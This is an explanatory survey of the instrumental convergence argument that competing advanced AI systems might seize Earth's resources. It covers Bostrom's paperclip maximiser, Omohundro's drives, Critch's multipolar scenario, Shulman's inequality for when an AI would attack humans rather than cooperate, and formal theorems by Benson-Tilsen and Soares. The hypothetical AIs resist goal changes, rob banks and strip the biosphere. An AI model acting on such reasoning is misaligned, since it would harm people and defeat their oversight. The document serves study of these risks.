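# Instrumental convergence toward resource acquisition: how competing advanced AI systems might reshape planetary resources

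## The claim and the terms it needs

Instrumental convergence is the idea that intelligent agents with very different aims would want many of the same things to help achieve them. An agent trying to cure a disease and one trying to fill the sky with balloons would both get further with more energy and raw material. Some researchers conclude from this that if several very capable AI systems competed for such resources, the growth of their mines, power plants, factories and computers might change the Earth's land, climate and living things on a huge scale, even if none of the systems intended that result.

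The best-known illustration of the idea involves only one AI system. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) imagined well-meaning programmers who make a big mistake in designing a goal system and end up with a machine, far cleverer than any human, whose top goal is to manufacture paperclips. The machine transforms "first all of earth and then increasing portions of space" into paperclip factories. It also resists any attempt to change its goal, because with a different goal it would make fewer paperclips.

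Paperclips make a useful example because nobody is likely to build such a machine and nobody has strong feelings about the product. *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, traces the example to a mailing-list post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk. The entry reports that many readers took it as a warning against giving a machine the wrong instruction. Yudkowsky has since said he meant that people give the machine some other goal, and its internal processes settle on an arbitrary one anyway. The difference hardly matters for the question of resources, because the machine uses up the iron in either case.

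Yudkowsky now makes the claim without whimsy. On the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares predict that if developers race to build machines cleverer than people, the likeliest outcome is an AI that uses up the Earth's resources for some goal of its own and kills humanity along the way (in the section *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*).

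In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021) describes a scenario with many AI systems. Competing technology firms sell software that can do a manager's job. Companies that decline to use it fall behind, so nearly all companies automate, and within a few years a web of firms in materials, construction, utilities and manufacturing can run without human workers. Loosely speaking, each firm maximises production in its own industry. People get cheap goods for a while, but farmland, drinking water and atmospheric oxygen, which humans need and the machines do not, eventually run down until humans can no longer survive, though no single firm or machine is the cause.

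### Agents and their goals

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* defines an agent as an entity, usually a person, capable of deliberation and action. In the argument about resources, the agent is an AI system that can compare courses of action and carry one out, but a company or a state can also fit the definition.

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something an agent wants because it helps to reach a final goal. Most people who want money want it instrumentally, but for a miser who loves the coins themselves, money is a final goal. "Want" here describes which options an agent selects and doesn't imply craving or feeling. Bostrom (2012) illustrates this in *The Superintelligent Will* with the example of tax returns. Filing one is an instrumental goal for many people because it keeps them out of trouble, but we wouldn't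 normally say they have a drive to do it.

In the same paper Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis, the claim that an agent of almost any intelligence could, in principle, have almost any final goal. "Intelligence" here means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, so a highly intelligent machine could have counting the grains of sand on one beach as its only final goal. The thesis is about which goals are possible, not which are likely or easy to build in, but if it is true, high intelligence alone does not guarantee that a machine will have good goals.

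### Expected utility

Much of the literature models a capable agent as one that maximises expected utility. The model is a rule for choosing when the agent cannot be sure what each option will lead to. Every possible outcome gets a number, its utility, which measures how strongly the agent prefers it. For each option, one multiplies the utility of every outcome by the probability of that outcome if the agent takes the option, and adds up the results:

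EU(A) = Σ P(o given A) × U(o)

Here A is the option, and the sum runs over all the outcomes o. The agent picks the option with the highest total.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. Taking it is worth 5 whatever the weather, because the walker stays dry but has to carry it. Leaving it at home is worth 0 if it rains and the walker gets wet, and 10 if it doesn't and the walker stays dry with free hands. The expected value of leaving it is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it.

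The sizes of these numbers matter as well as their order. Suppose taking the umbrella is worth 4, a soaking 2 and free hands 8. The walker ranks the outcomes as before, but leaving the umbrella now scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, which is more than the 4 for taking it. An agent's willingness to gamble, or to give something up for safety, depends on how much it prefers one outcome to another.

The formula allows for unselfish agents, since utility can depend on a stranger's welfare or on the number of paperclips in the universe. Achieving an instrumental goal affects the sum by changing the probabilities of outcomes. A second factory may have no utility in itself for the paperclip maximiser, but owning one makes outcomes with more paperclips more likely, which raises the total for any plan that includes building it.

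The theory describes real people poorly, and the encyclopedia treats it as an account of how agents should choose. Real AI systems may or may not come close to it. In the argument about resources, it is an idealisation of what a very competent pursuer of goals would do.

### One power or several

Bostrom (2003) defines a superintelligence as a system that far outperforms the best humans in practically every field, including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997, does not qualify because it could only play chess. Nor does a large corporation or the whole scientific community. They achieve things that no individual could, but they are too loosely joined to count as one intellect, and at some tasks they are much worse than a single person. The scientific community cannot hold a conversation, for example. Critch's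 automated firms might not qualify either, because his story requires only that machines can run an industrial economy without human help.

The outcome depends heavily on how many such systems there are and how they compare in strength. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, introduced the term "singleton" for one extreme, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain. The definition is broad enough to include a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, or a machine that no one could thwart. In discussions of AI, the word usually has a narrower meaning, a single agent that has no serious rival and can set policy for the whole world, as the paperclip maximiser can once it has won.

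A multipolar world is one in which several agents of comparable power exist at once. *Multipolar Scenarios*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, similarly defines the AI case as one in which no single AI or agent takes over the world. The agents may fight, trade, sign treaties or ignore each other. But none of them can decide alone how much they will all dig up or burn in total, whereas Bostrom took the ability to solve global coordination problems to be the one property that all singletons share.

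### What counts as a resource

In this argument, a resource is anything an agent could put to many different uses. Resource acquisition means gaining control of a resource, whether by buying it, building it, stealing it or taking it by force. Energy and matter are the most basic kinds. Bostrom's 2012 list of basic resources also includes space and time, and Bostrom supposed that mature technology could make such resources useful for almost any goal.

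Land gives an agent space for machines, access to the minerals underneath and the sunlight that falls on it. People and most known species also live there. Computing power is matter and energy arranged to calculate. A software agent runs on it, so having more lets the agent think faster or for longer, or run more copies of itself. Money is a claim on what other people own, and it works only while they honour the claim. In one version of Critch's story, the firms give up human currencies when the banks become too slow for them.

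The last kind of resource is a defensible position, or stronghold, and its value depends on which other agents are present. A stronghold is a site, stockpile or network that an agent defends so that rivals cannot dislodge it. It might be a power plant behind a guarded perimeter, or a set of backup copies spread across places that no single attacker could reach. Building strongholds takes energy and materials, so an agent that wants security has a use for those resources even if it doesn't need to make anything else.

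### The argument in six premises

Laid out step by step, the argument runs as follows.

1. More resources help with most goals. For a wide range of final goals, an agent with more energy, matter, computing power and the rest has a better chance of success, or succeeds more fully.
2. Capable systems will therefore pursue resources. They will notice that resources are useful, and will act on it.
3. The pursuit will not stop at a modest level. The hard case is an agent with a bounded goal, meaning one that it can fully or almost fully reach with limited resources, such as making exactly 32 paperclips.
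4. Several comparable systems will do this at once, and rivalry will weaken restraint. A system that might have held back on its own will hold back less when others are expanding.
5. The growth of these systems will transform the Earth before they move into space, or while they do. The means is industrial expansion: the growth of automated mines, factories, power plants and computers that build more of themselves.
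6. Nobody will pay the cost of sparing the Earth. Leaving a forest or an ocean alone means going without whatever an agent could have made of it, and no agent with the power to spare it will accept that loss.

If all six premises are true, competing AI systems will remake the surface of the planet even though none of them set out to do so. Each premise assumes the earlier ones, and modest doubts compound. Someone who thought each premise 90% likely, given the ones before it, would put the probability of all six at about 53%.

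Writers often treat the first three as a single thesis called instrumental convergence. In Bostrom's 2012 formulation, certain instrumental goals would raise the chances of success for a wide range of final goals and situations, and many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. This infers a claim about behaviour from a claim about usefulness. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) uses "convergent instrumental goal" to mean only something that is useful for a wide range of final goals. David Thorstad (2026), a critic of the wider case for AI catastrophe, argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that this case rests on a strong version of the thesis. Premise 1 by itself is a weak version, because it could be true even if AI systems took only what they needed for the task in hand.

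Unlike the other premises, Premise 4 isn't needed for the paperclip story, because a lone machine could do everything Bostrom described. Rivalry adds a second route to the same outcome, because competing systems might not leave the Earth alone even if they had some inclination to. Bostrom's 2012 paper left this route mostly unexplored. Its main conclusion about unlimited acquisition concerns a superintelligent singleton, and Bostrom warned that the reasons become complicated for agents who may have powerful rivals, in ways "that we do not currently fully comprehend".

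### Hatred and data centres

The argument does not require an AI that hates people. Yudkowsky gave the example of pulp science-fiction magazine covers on which a bug-eyed alien carries off a woman in a torn dress, and Bostrom borrowed it in 2012. The artist gave the alien a human desire that it had no reason to have. Assuming that an AI would hate humanity makes a similar mistake. An alien would at least have evolved, so it might plausibly have motives related to food, injury or rivals, but an artificial mind need have none of them.

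The argument does require an indifferent agent, meaning one whose final goals do not depend on what happens to a given place or group. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares responds to the hope that such an agent would leave people alone because it has no particular reason to go out of its way to kill them. He begins with Yudkowsky's line that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, but "you are made of atoms which it can use for something else". Yudkowsky put this in economic terms in a challenge that the economist Bryan Caplan (2016) answered point by point. Yudkowsky argued that a living person represents an opportunity cost to a paperclip maximiser, that is, the value of the best alternative use it gives up. The same would apply to the rest of the biosphere, which includes all life on Earth and the soil, water and air it lives in.

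The argument is separate from concerns about the electricity and water that data centres use today. Human companies build those data centres for human customers, and governments can tax them, refuse them permits or shut them down. Someone could accept or reject all six premises whether they think the present environmental harm is serious or trivial. Today's construction matters to the argument mainly because any much faster growth would start from it.

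## Why more resources would serve almost any goal

The standard case for the first premise comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007), he named resource acquisition as one of four natural drives of self-improving AI systems, along with efficiency, self-preservation and creativity. The argument became well known through a conference paper, *The basic AI drives* (2008). Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) later examined that paper as one of five cases in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*.

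### A robot that only wants to win at chess

Omohundro's main example is a chess robot, because its goal is simple and sounds harmless. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), the robot's utility function rewards winning as many games as possible against good players. More computing power would help the robot choose better moves, and money would buy it chess books and tutors. Omohundro concluded that the robot would therefore be motivated to break into computers and rob banks.

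The machine could harm a bank's staff without malice, because its utility function values only games won and the harm doesn't count against the plan. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the published version of the talk that accompanied the 2008 paper, Omohundro compared the machine to a human sociopath obsessed with chess. The police would still affect its decisions, because a robot in custody wins no games. Omohundro thought society should use this, and called for laws and enforcement for machines as well as cooperative goals in their design.

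The robot would also want its resources soon. If an extra computer adds ten wins a month, getting it a year earlier adds 120 wins. The robot would have this reason to hurry even if it were alone in the world. Omohundro added that when there are other agents, being first is also an advantage, because whoever takes a resource can stop others from using it. Systems would therefore search for unclaimed resources and try to reach each new region before anyone else. Most resources are in space, so Omohundro expected the search to lead there eventually.

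Other agents already own many of the resources on Earth. Omohundro lists ways to get them, from trade through manipulation and theft to domination and murder. A chess-playing robot whose utility function counts only wins would compare these methods by how many wins it expected from each, regardless of whether they were ethical. It might well buy a computer rather than steal one if theft carried a large risk of being unplugged.

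A system can also make better use of the resources it has. Omohundro expected agents to look for new ways to use existing resources, such as solar and fusion energy, and to improve their own algorithms. Under his "resource balance principle," the last unit of a resource given to each part of a system should add the same amount to expected utility, since otherwise the system could gain by moving a unit from one part to another. By the same logic, a robot that could win more games by rewriting its search program than by buying a second computer should rewrite the program first. But greater efficiency doesn't necessarily reduce the robot's reason to acquire hardware, since a second computer may add more wins with the better program than with the old one.

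Omohundro needed a further argument to show that real AI systems would reason this way, whatever their design. In the talk he appealed to a theorem from economics that an agent can be exploited if it doesn't act as if it maximises expected utility. His example is someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. This person could drive in circles forever, using up time and energy without ending up better off. Markets and evolution remove such weaknesses only when a competitor is exploiting them, but an AI that can inspect and rewrite itself could look for all of them in advance.

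Bostrom was less sure that an agent would make its beliefs coherent. An agent that doesn't expect to meet a clever bookmaker, or that refuses all bets, loses little by having some incoherent beliefs, and fixing them takes effort. But an agent doesn't need perfectly coherent beliefs to see that resources are useful. A chess robot with some inconsistent beliefs could still work out that a faster computer would help it win.

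### What Omohundro meant by a drive

In the abstract of his 2008 paper, Omohundro defined drives as tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". His claim is about default behaviour, so a chess robot whose utility function heavily penalised theft would not refute it, because the penalty would be counteracting the drive.

Bostrom granted that the word "drive" is short and evocative, but objected that it suggests a psychological urge that willpower can sometimes resist. He used the tax-return example in the previous section to distinguish such urges from instrumental goals. A page on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website makes a similar point with a robot sent to fetch coffee. The robot needs no survival instinct to avoid being hit by a truck as it crosses the road, since it can't fetch coffee if it is smashed.

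The word "drive" can suggest an urge that outlasts its purpose, as when a person goes on hoarding food long after a famine has ended. An instrumental goal lasts only as long as the agent thinks it helps. If the chess robot learned that more computing power would no longer improve its play, it would lose its reason to seek more. The sections that follow therefore use "instrumental goal", except when discussing Omohundro's own work.

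Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, argued that if your goal is to play good chess, and more resources would help you play better, then you should try to get more resources. He held that this reasoning applies to anything trying to accomplish something, including companies, committees and bacteria. The exceptions he allowed were "perverse" goals, such as turning oneself off. The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* adds another exception, the goal of using as few resources as possible.

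The one-sentence version of the argument omits what the robot gives up to acquire resources. If more resources would help, the robot has some reason to get them, but playing chess might still be the better next step. Omohundro's longer versions allow for this trade-off, but a reader who knows only the slogan could easily conclude that more resources are worth any sacrifice.

A drive may also be hard to counteract reliably. In the 2008 talk, Omohundro imagined engineers trying to stop a system from improving itself by giving it a kind of revulsion at changing its own code. The system might respond by building a second agent to do the forbidden computations. By 2016 he had seen no evidence that designing good goals is extremely hard, but he warned that simple fixes tend to bring back the same behaviour in a more complicated form.

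### Bostrom's version

Bostrom developed the idea into the instrumental convergence thesis, which gave the subject its name. He argued that certain instrumental values (that is, instrumental goals) would make success more likely "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and so are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents".

Bostrom worded his thesis to allow for goals and situations in which resources don't help, and for agents that don't pursue resources even when they would help. He added that more intelligent agents are more likely to recognise what would help them. An explainer published by the IEET, a technology-ethics institute, compares the thesis to what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls a "good trick" in evolution. Eyesight is useful in nearly all environments, so unrelated lineages have evolved it repeatedly. Bostrom's claim is broader, because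 his agents differ in their final goals as well as their environments.

Bostrom's version differs slightly from Omohundro's. Omohundro wrote mostly about better outcomes, such as more games won, while Bostrom wrote about the chances of reaching a goal. Bostrom's thesis can therefore cover an agent that would gain nothing from having more of anything but could still be more certain of success.

Bostrom gave several reasons why a superintelligence with no social life might still want extensive resources. He noted that people usually want far more than they need to stay alive, and that they use much of the surplus to pursue status, mates and influence. But he called it "entirely unwarranted" to suppose that a superintelligence without these social motives would be content with a modest amount, perhaps enough computing power to run its mind and some virtual reality.

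The usefulness of a resource depends on technology. Iron ore is no help to a chess program that has no mine, smelter or factory. Bostrom argued that an agent with mature technology could use matter and free energy (energy that can still do useful work) for almost any purpose, such as building more computers, creating living things or simulating whole civilisations. More materials therefore become worth taking as an agent's technology improves.

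Security can also use up resources. Bostrom thought that backup systems, perimeter defences and similar projects could easily consume more than one planet's worth of material.

Expansion might also take far fewer of an agent's existing resources. Bostrom had in mind von Neumann probes, spacecraft that repair themselves and build copies of themselves from whatever they find. The agent has to design and launch only one successful probe, since the copies are made from local material. If every probe builds one copy in each round, there are just over a million probes after 20 rounds, and the resources originally spent per probe have fallen to about a millionth of what they were. Another star system is then worth taking even if it adds very little.

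Bostrom argued that even agents whose goals seem confined to one place could benefit from resources elsewhere. A superintelligence that cares only about its home planet could use outside material to build computers that work out better ways to arrange the planet, and to put stronger defences around it. These benefits might shrink quickly, but if expansion also takes less and less effort, it may never stop being worthwhile.

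It might seem that an impatient agent would stop eventually, because resources that arrive in the distant future would be worth almost nothing to it now. Bostrom replied that distant costs shrink as well. Suppose the agent multiplies the value of anything by a fraction *d* for each year it has to wait. A probe launched in year *t* costs *c* at that time, and *k* years later it brings in resources worth *v*. Its value today is:

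d^(t+k) × v − d^t × c = d^t × (d^k × v − c)

The launch date *t* affects the size of the result but not its sign. If launching a probe is worthwhile this year, an identical launch in a hundred million years is worthwhile too.

However, impatience can stop the expansion from starting. If *d* is 0.95 and the journey takes 100 years, *d*^*k* is about 0.006, so the agent will launch a probe only if the resources are worth around 170 times its cost. Bostrom's conclusion therefore applies most strongly to patient agents and very cheap probes.

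### The agent that wants 32 paperclips

Bostrom argued that even an agent whose only final goal is to make 32 paperclips could go on acquiring resources without limit after making them. An expected-utility maximiser is never completely certain of anything, including whether it has counted correctly and whether every paperclip meets the specification, so it could keep using extra resources to check again.

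Suppose the agent's utility is 1 if there really are 32 good paperclips and 0 otherwise. After building them, it thinks there is a 1% chance that something is wrong. Each check finds and corrects 90% of the remaining errors. The first check reduces the chance of failure from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, which adds 0.009 to expected utility. The second adds 0.0009. The tenth adds only nine trillionths, but that is still more than zero, so an agent with no better option will choose it.

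Now suppose that doing each check also lowers the agent's utility by one millionth of a unit. The fourth check is worth doing because its benefit is nine millionths. The benefit of the fifth is only 0.9 millionths, which is less than the utility lost by doing it, so the agent stops after four.

The example therefore depends on Bostrom's stated assumption that there is "no relevant cost to the agent" of acquiring more. A cost is relevant only if it affects something the agent values. Electricity bills and ruined forests don't matter to an agent that cares only about its 32 paperclips. A relevant cost could come from a penalty for using resources that the designers had included in the goal, or from the outside world. If there were a one-in-a-million chance that seizing another power station would provoke someone into destroying the paperclips, the agent would have the same reason to stop as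 in the second calculation.

A singleton has no serious rivals to provoke, so the assumption that acquiring more resources has no downside is most plausible for it. But even if it has reason to make another check, it may not need another planet to do so. Bostrom claimed only that such an agent *could* pursue unlimited resources. Thorstad's criticism, discussed later, is partly about how much more the argument for catastrophe has to show.

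### Where Bostrom thought the argument might fail

Bostrom set out several qualifications, some of which concern competition among AI systems.

Bostrom wrote that agents may often find it isn't worthwhile to gather more resources if they lack the technology to acquire them easily or turn raw material into useful infrastructure. A company today doesn't usually buy a desert just because it contains silicon, even if it has spare cash. Bostrom also listed reasons why even a singleton might decide not to develop a technology. It might foresee no use for the technology, judge that developing it would take more resources than it was worth, or fear that it would threaten the singleton's own stability. It might also have a final value that forbids that line of development, or have bound itself by a commitment. Any of these reasons could keep it from building the self-copying machines that make expansion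 easy.

Acquiring more resources may also not benefit an agent that competes with others of similar power. Bostrom gives the example of an agent that starts late and finds that its rivals have already taken all the cosmic resources within reach. Such an agent may give up, but competition can also give an agent a reason to hurry if it expects the resources to be gone soon, which is the first-mover advantage Omohundro describes.

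Bostrom said nobody yet fully understood the strategic situation of a superintelligence that has rivals, or even just suspects it does, and he thought this situation might limit his examples in important ways. In one of his cases, an agent suspects it is living in a computer simulation run by another superintelligence, and what it has reason to do depends on what kind of simulation it thinks it is in.

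He also warned against predicting specific actions. Even if an agent has a strong reason to acquire resources, it may do so in ways no human would think of, perhaps using physics nobody has discovered yet.

### When cooperation pays better

Bostrom accepted that an agent with an indifferent goal might behave well as long as doing so served that goal. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, examined when this would be true of an AI system that might defeat humanity but couldn't be confident of doing so. Shulman argued that Omohundro's drives are less threatening in such a system than in a very powerful one. An attack is less likely to succeed, and the AI has less motive to attempt one because it must weigh attacking against what it would gain by cooperating.

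The comparison can be written as a simple inequality. Let *p* be the AI's chance of winning a conflict, *W* the utility of winning, *L* the utility of losing and *C* the utility of cooperating. The AI does better by attacking only if:

p × W + (1 − p) × L > C

Suppose an AI values winning a conflict with humans at 100 and losing at 0, and humans offer it 1% of the world's resources for peace. For a paperclip maximiser that values every paperclip equally, the offer is worth about 1, so it should attack if its chance of winning is above 1%. An AI that is almost satisfied with a small share might value the same offer at 99, so it should attack only if its chance of winning is above 99%.

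This is why Shulman suggested building systems whose demands for resources are easy to satisfy, if building systems known to be safe proves infeasible. He also suggested that people make credible commitments that narrow the gap between what an AI can get by cooperating and what it can get by winning. Both proposals depend on the AI having goals that a limited amount of resources could largely satisfy. According to the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, a superintelligence would probably care about many strange things, including open-ended preferences that no fixed amount could satisfy. A single such preference could make a small share unattractive to the AI.

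Thompson (2025) used an economic model to argue that, under surprisingly weak conditions, even an acquisitive superintelligence would not take everything. If people can flee to a rival AI, competition for them limits how badly any one AI can treat them. If a single AI controls everyone, it benefits from what people produce in future, much as a secure dictator gains more from taxing farmers every year than from seizing all their grain at once. An AI with no long-term stake might still trade, because people can withhold goods they have not yet made. People fare worse in each case than in the one before. All three cases seem to require people to produce something the AI values, but an AI with an automated economy might have little use for human labour.

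Some early writers went further and argued that intelligence itself favours cooperation. J. Storrs Hall, a nanotechnology researcher, expected that once AI systems help to design their successors, those that promote their own ideas will have an evolutionary edge, so machines will become self-interested. But he thought a self-interested AI might want to be moral for its own good. He cited as evidence computer tournaments run by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, in which programs played the Prisoner's Dilemma. In a single round of this game, each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does. Yet when successful programs had more descendants, populations of cooperators emerged.

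In his talk *Ethics for Machines*, Hall called the pattern a moral ladder. A strategy slightly nicer than its neighbours can do well because the nicer players find each other and cooperate. A much nicer one is "eaten alive" if it arrives among cheats too early. An AI could learn this without years of painful experience, and could publish the source code of its utility function to show others it was trustworthy. He ended by predicting that in 50 years AI systems might be essentially the only really moral creatures.

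Waser (2008), in *Discovering the Foundations of a Universal System of Ethics*, described ethics as an attractor, a pattern that intelligent behaviour tends to settle into from many starting points. He drew on human and evolutionary history and on the economic benefits of cooperation. Waser thought people should teach machines why they should be nice rather than wait for this to happen. In a later paper, *Implementing a Safe "Seed" Self*, he called for moral emotions that an AI could not edit out of itself.

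Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, replied that greater intelligence would probably not produce benevolence unless designers worked to instill it. An AI might be kind because it benefits from kindness, but Cannon (2010), reporting on a talk by Fox, explained that this depends on whether others can monitor, punish and reward the AI. According to a LessWrong entry that draws on Fox and Shulman's paper, benevolence is useful to an AI only while humans have roughly as much power as it does. Axelrod's programs met this condition because they all played the same game with the same moves.

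Hall's argument is more convincing for AI systems of similar strength dealing with each other. They could offer rewards and threaten punishments, and Omohundro's own website, Self-Aware Systems (2009), carried a similar argument that the harm from conflict gives them a reason to coexist. But cooperation mainly changes how agents get resources, and need not change how much they want. Omohundro's list of methods included trade from the start. Two systems that trusted each other could build mines and factories with resources they would otherwise have put into weapons, so peace might speed up their use of the Earth unless they also agreed to limit it.

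## Mathematical models of agents that gather resources

Omohundro and Bostrom argued mostly in words. Later researchers tried to prove parts of their argument mathematically, which makes its assumptions easier to see. Some assume an agent's goals are known and work out when it would take resources from a place it doesn't care about. Others study how many of an agent's possible goals would give it a reason to keep its options open.

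### A universe of regions

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, model a universe with a finite number of regions. Each region has a state, as a field might be wild, ploughed or paved. A single agent acts in all the regions. At each time step, it allocates resources among them and keeps the rest. The resources it allocates to a region determine what it can do there; for example, it can't plough a field without a plough. An action can change the region's state, and it can also use up resources, return them or produce new ones.

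In this model, a resource is anything that makes more actions possible. Energy and metal are resources, and so is technology, since a smelting technique lets the agent turn ore into metal. The model also covers space travel, because the agent cannot act in a distant region until it has obtained and spent the resources needed to get there.

The agent's utility is the sum of the utilities it assigns to the regions:

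U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

Here s₁ is the state of region 1, and so on. Only the final states count toward the total. The agent picks a strategy that its resources allow and that leads to the highest total. Resources left over at the end are worth nothing, so the agent has only instrumental reasons to gather them. Unlike Omohundro's chess robot, it also has no reason to hurry as long as enough time steps remain.

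The agent is indifferent to region *i* if Uᵢ has the same value for every state the region could be in. The question is whether it would then leave the region alone.

### Free lunches and cheap lunches

Suppose the agent puts a set of resources Rᵢ into region *i*, takes an action there, and gets back a set Rᵢ′. Benson-Tilsen and Soares used these sets to define four terms:

- A null action produces no new resources: Rᵢ′ ⊆ Rᵢ. The agent might still take it because it likes the effect on the region.
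- An action preserves resources if the agent gets back everything it put in: Rᵢ′ ⊇ Rᵢ.
- A cheap lunch is a plan for one region in which every action preserves resources and at least one action is not null.
- A free lunch is a cheap lunch that needs no resources to begin with.

Their example of a cheap lunch is making solar panels, which takes a lot of energy at first but returns it later. The formal definition is stricter, because it requires the agent to get everything back at every step. Solar panels qualify only if one time step is long enough to build them and recover the energy.

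A cheap lunch is compatible with the agent's plans for other regions if it borrows only resources that those plans leave idle. The paper's lemma concerns an agent that is producing nothing in region *i*, is indifferent to that region, and has a compatible cheap lunch available there. If *b* is its present strategy and *c* is the same strategy with the lunch added, then *c* is feasible and

U(c) = U(b)

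Adding the lunch does no harm, so if *b* was optimal, *c* is too. This gives the first theorem, that at least one optimal strategy takes something from the region. But the agent might have no use for what it takes, and then leaving the region alone could be just as good.

The main theorem covers the case where the resources are useful. Let *u* be the highest utility the agent can get from the other regions without any resources from region *i*. Suppose that a compatible cheap lunch in region *i* would supply what the agent needs for some better strategy *b* in the other regions, so that

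U(b) > u

Then, if the agent is indifferent to region *i*, every optimal strategy includes at least one action that produces resources there. A strategy that takes nothing from region *i* gains at most *u* from the other regions, and region *i* adds the same amount to the total whatever its state. A strategy that includes the lunch therefore always does better.

Another theorem extends this to an agent that does care about the region. Let Δuᵢ be the largest difference that the state of region *i* can make to the agent's utility. The same conclusion follows if U(b) > u + Δuᵢ.

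For example, suppose the agent has a workshop next to a meadow. It values only the paperclips in the workshop. Each is worth 1 and takes one unit of energy to make. The agent has 30 units of energy and five idle machines, so it can make 30 paperclips without touching the meadow, and *u* = 30. If it sends the machines into the meadow for one time step, they cut down and burn everything growing there, then return intact with 20 units of energy. The agent can then make 50 paperclips. Since 50 is more than 30, every optimal strategy takes something from the meadow.

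Now suppose the agent values a wild meadow at 15 and a bare one at 0. Leaving it wild gives a total of 30 + 15 = 45, which is still less than 50, so the agent strips it. If the agent valued the wild meadow at 25, leaving it wild would give 55, so the agent would leave it alone. The agent spares the meadow only if it values it at more than the 20 paperclips it could make from it.

The meadow can also survive if the agent gains nothing there. The workshop might have room for only 30 paperclips, which would make the extra energy useless. Or taking the machines away from their current work might mean making 25 fewer paperclips, which is more than the trip would add.

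The theorem establishes that the agent takes something from the region, but not that it takes everything or does any damage. It would still apply if the machines could get their 20 units of energy by collecting fallen branches. Whether the meadow survives depends on how the most productive actions affect it and on how much energy the workshop can use.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares argued that the real Earth has plenty of resources for an agent to take. They put the energy from sunlight at about 10 million joules per square metre of land per day, and the chemical energy in living matter at about 100 million joules per square metre. On these figures, burning all the plants on a piece of land would yield about as much energy as ten days of sunlight.

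They also used the model to answer people who expect powerful AI systems to ignore the Earth because space has far more resources. Richer resources elsewhere don't protect the Earth if the agent can use the energy from both places. To conclude that the agent would leave the Earth alone, one would have to show that it would lose more than it gained by stripping the Earth as well. Their answer to Waser matches Shulman's comparison of attack with cooperation, in that the agent trades only as long as trading brings in more than taking.

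### Caring about a region may not protect it

The paper's example is a toy world called the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X means disordered. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which gives it one unit of energy and permanently turns the bit into an X. It can also use one unit of energy to change a 0 to a 1 or the reverse. Its utility is the number of 1s, with each region weighted by how much the agent cares about it.

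If the agent gives a region a weight of zero, and there are enough 0s elsewhere for the agent to improve, it burns every bit in that region or all but one. If it gives the region a positive weight, every optimal strategy still leaves at most one 0 there, because the agent burns the others or turns them into 1s.

Suppose people live in a region of four bits that they want to read 1010, and the only other region reads 0000. If the agent gives each 1 in the human region a weight of 1 and each 1 in the other region a weight of 3, its best strategy is to burn all four human bits and use the energy to turn the other region into 1111. Its utility rises from 2 to 12. If the weights are swapped, it burns bits in the other region to turn the human region into 1111. The agent now gives more weight to the human region, but people still don't get the pattern they wanted.

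Benson-Tilsen and Soares concluded that the region where humans live would not necessarily be safe just because an agent cared about what happened there. People's preferences are complicated, and an agent that pushes a region towards some other extreme is unlikely to satisfy them by accident. They suggested that designers could either avoid building powerful agents that maximise a utility function or give such an agent a goal that captures what people want.

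Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objected that the part about indifferent agents is true but unsurprising. As an example, Thorstad cares little for the welfare of coffee beans and grinds them every morning. Benson-Tilsen and Soares had already acknowledged that their theorems are not mathematically difficult and would seem trivial to anyone who already found Omohundro's argument obvious. The model adds a list of conditions, so someone who thinks an AI system would leave people alone can be asked which condition fails.

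Thorstad's more serious objection concerns agents that do care about people. For these agents, the theorem describes a trade-off between regions, and moral philosophers have proposed many ways to stop such trade-offs from becoming monstrous, such as absolute limits on what an agent may do or a ceiling on the utility it can gain. An AI could also estimate how likely people are to judge an action morally acceptable and rule out actions that score too low. Thorstad added that designers choose the regions' weights and could give the human region a large one.

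The 1111 case shows why a large weight may not be enough, since the agent also has to value the right things about the region. Thorstad's other proposals are more promising, but they change either the agent's goal or how it chooses, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares had already named both as ways to avoid the problem. The dispute is about how hard it would be to make such changes reliably, which the theorems don't settle.

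### Counting goals

Benson-Tilsen and Soares took the agent's goal as given and didn't work out how many possible goals would lead an agent to behave this way. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) took up a related question, using a standard model from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards.

The model is a Markov decision process. It has a finite number of states, and each action leads to a new state with a fixed probability. A reward function gives every state a number, and a policy specifies what the agent does in each state. The optimal policy collects the most reward over time. A discount rate, γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. When γ is close to 1, they count almost as much as immediate ones.

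Imagine a robot at a junction where every door locks behind it. The left door leads to a closet. The right door leads to a hall, where the robot can choose one of three rooms. It then stays forever in the closet or the room it chose. A patient robot should go wherever the permanent reward is highest.

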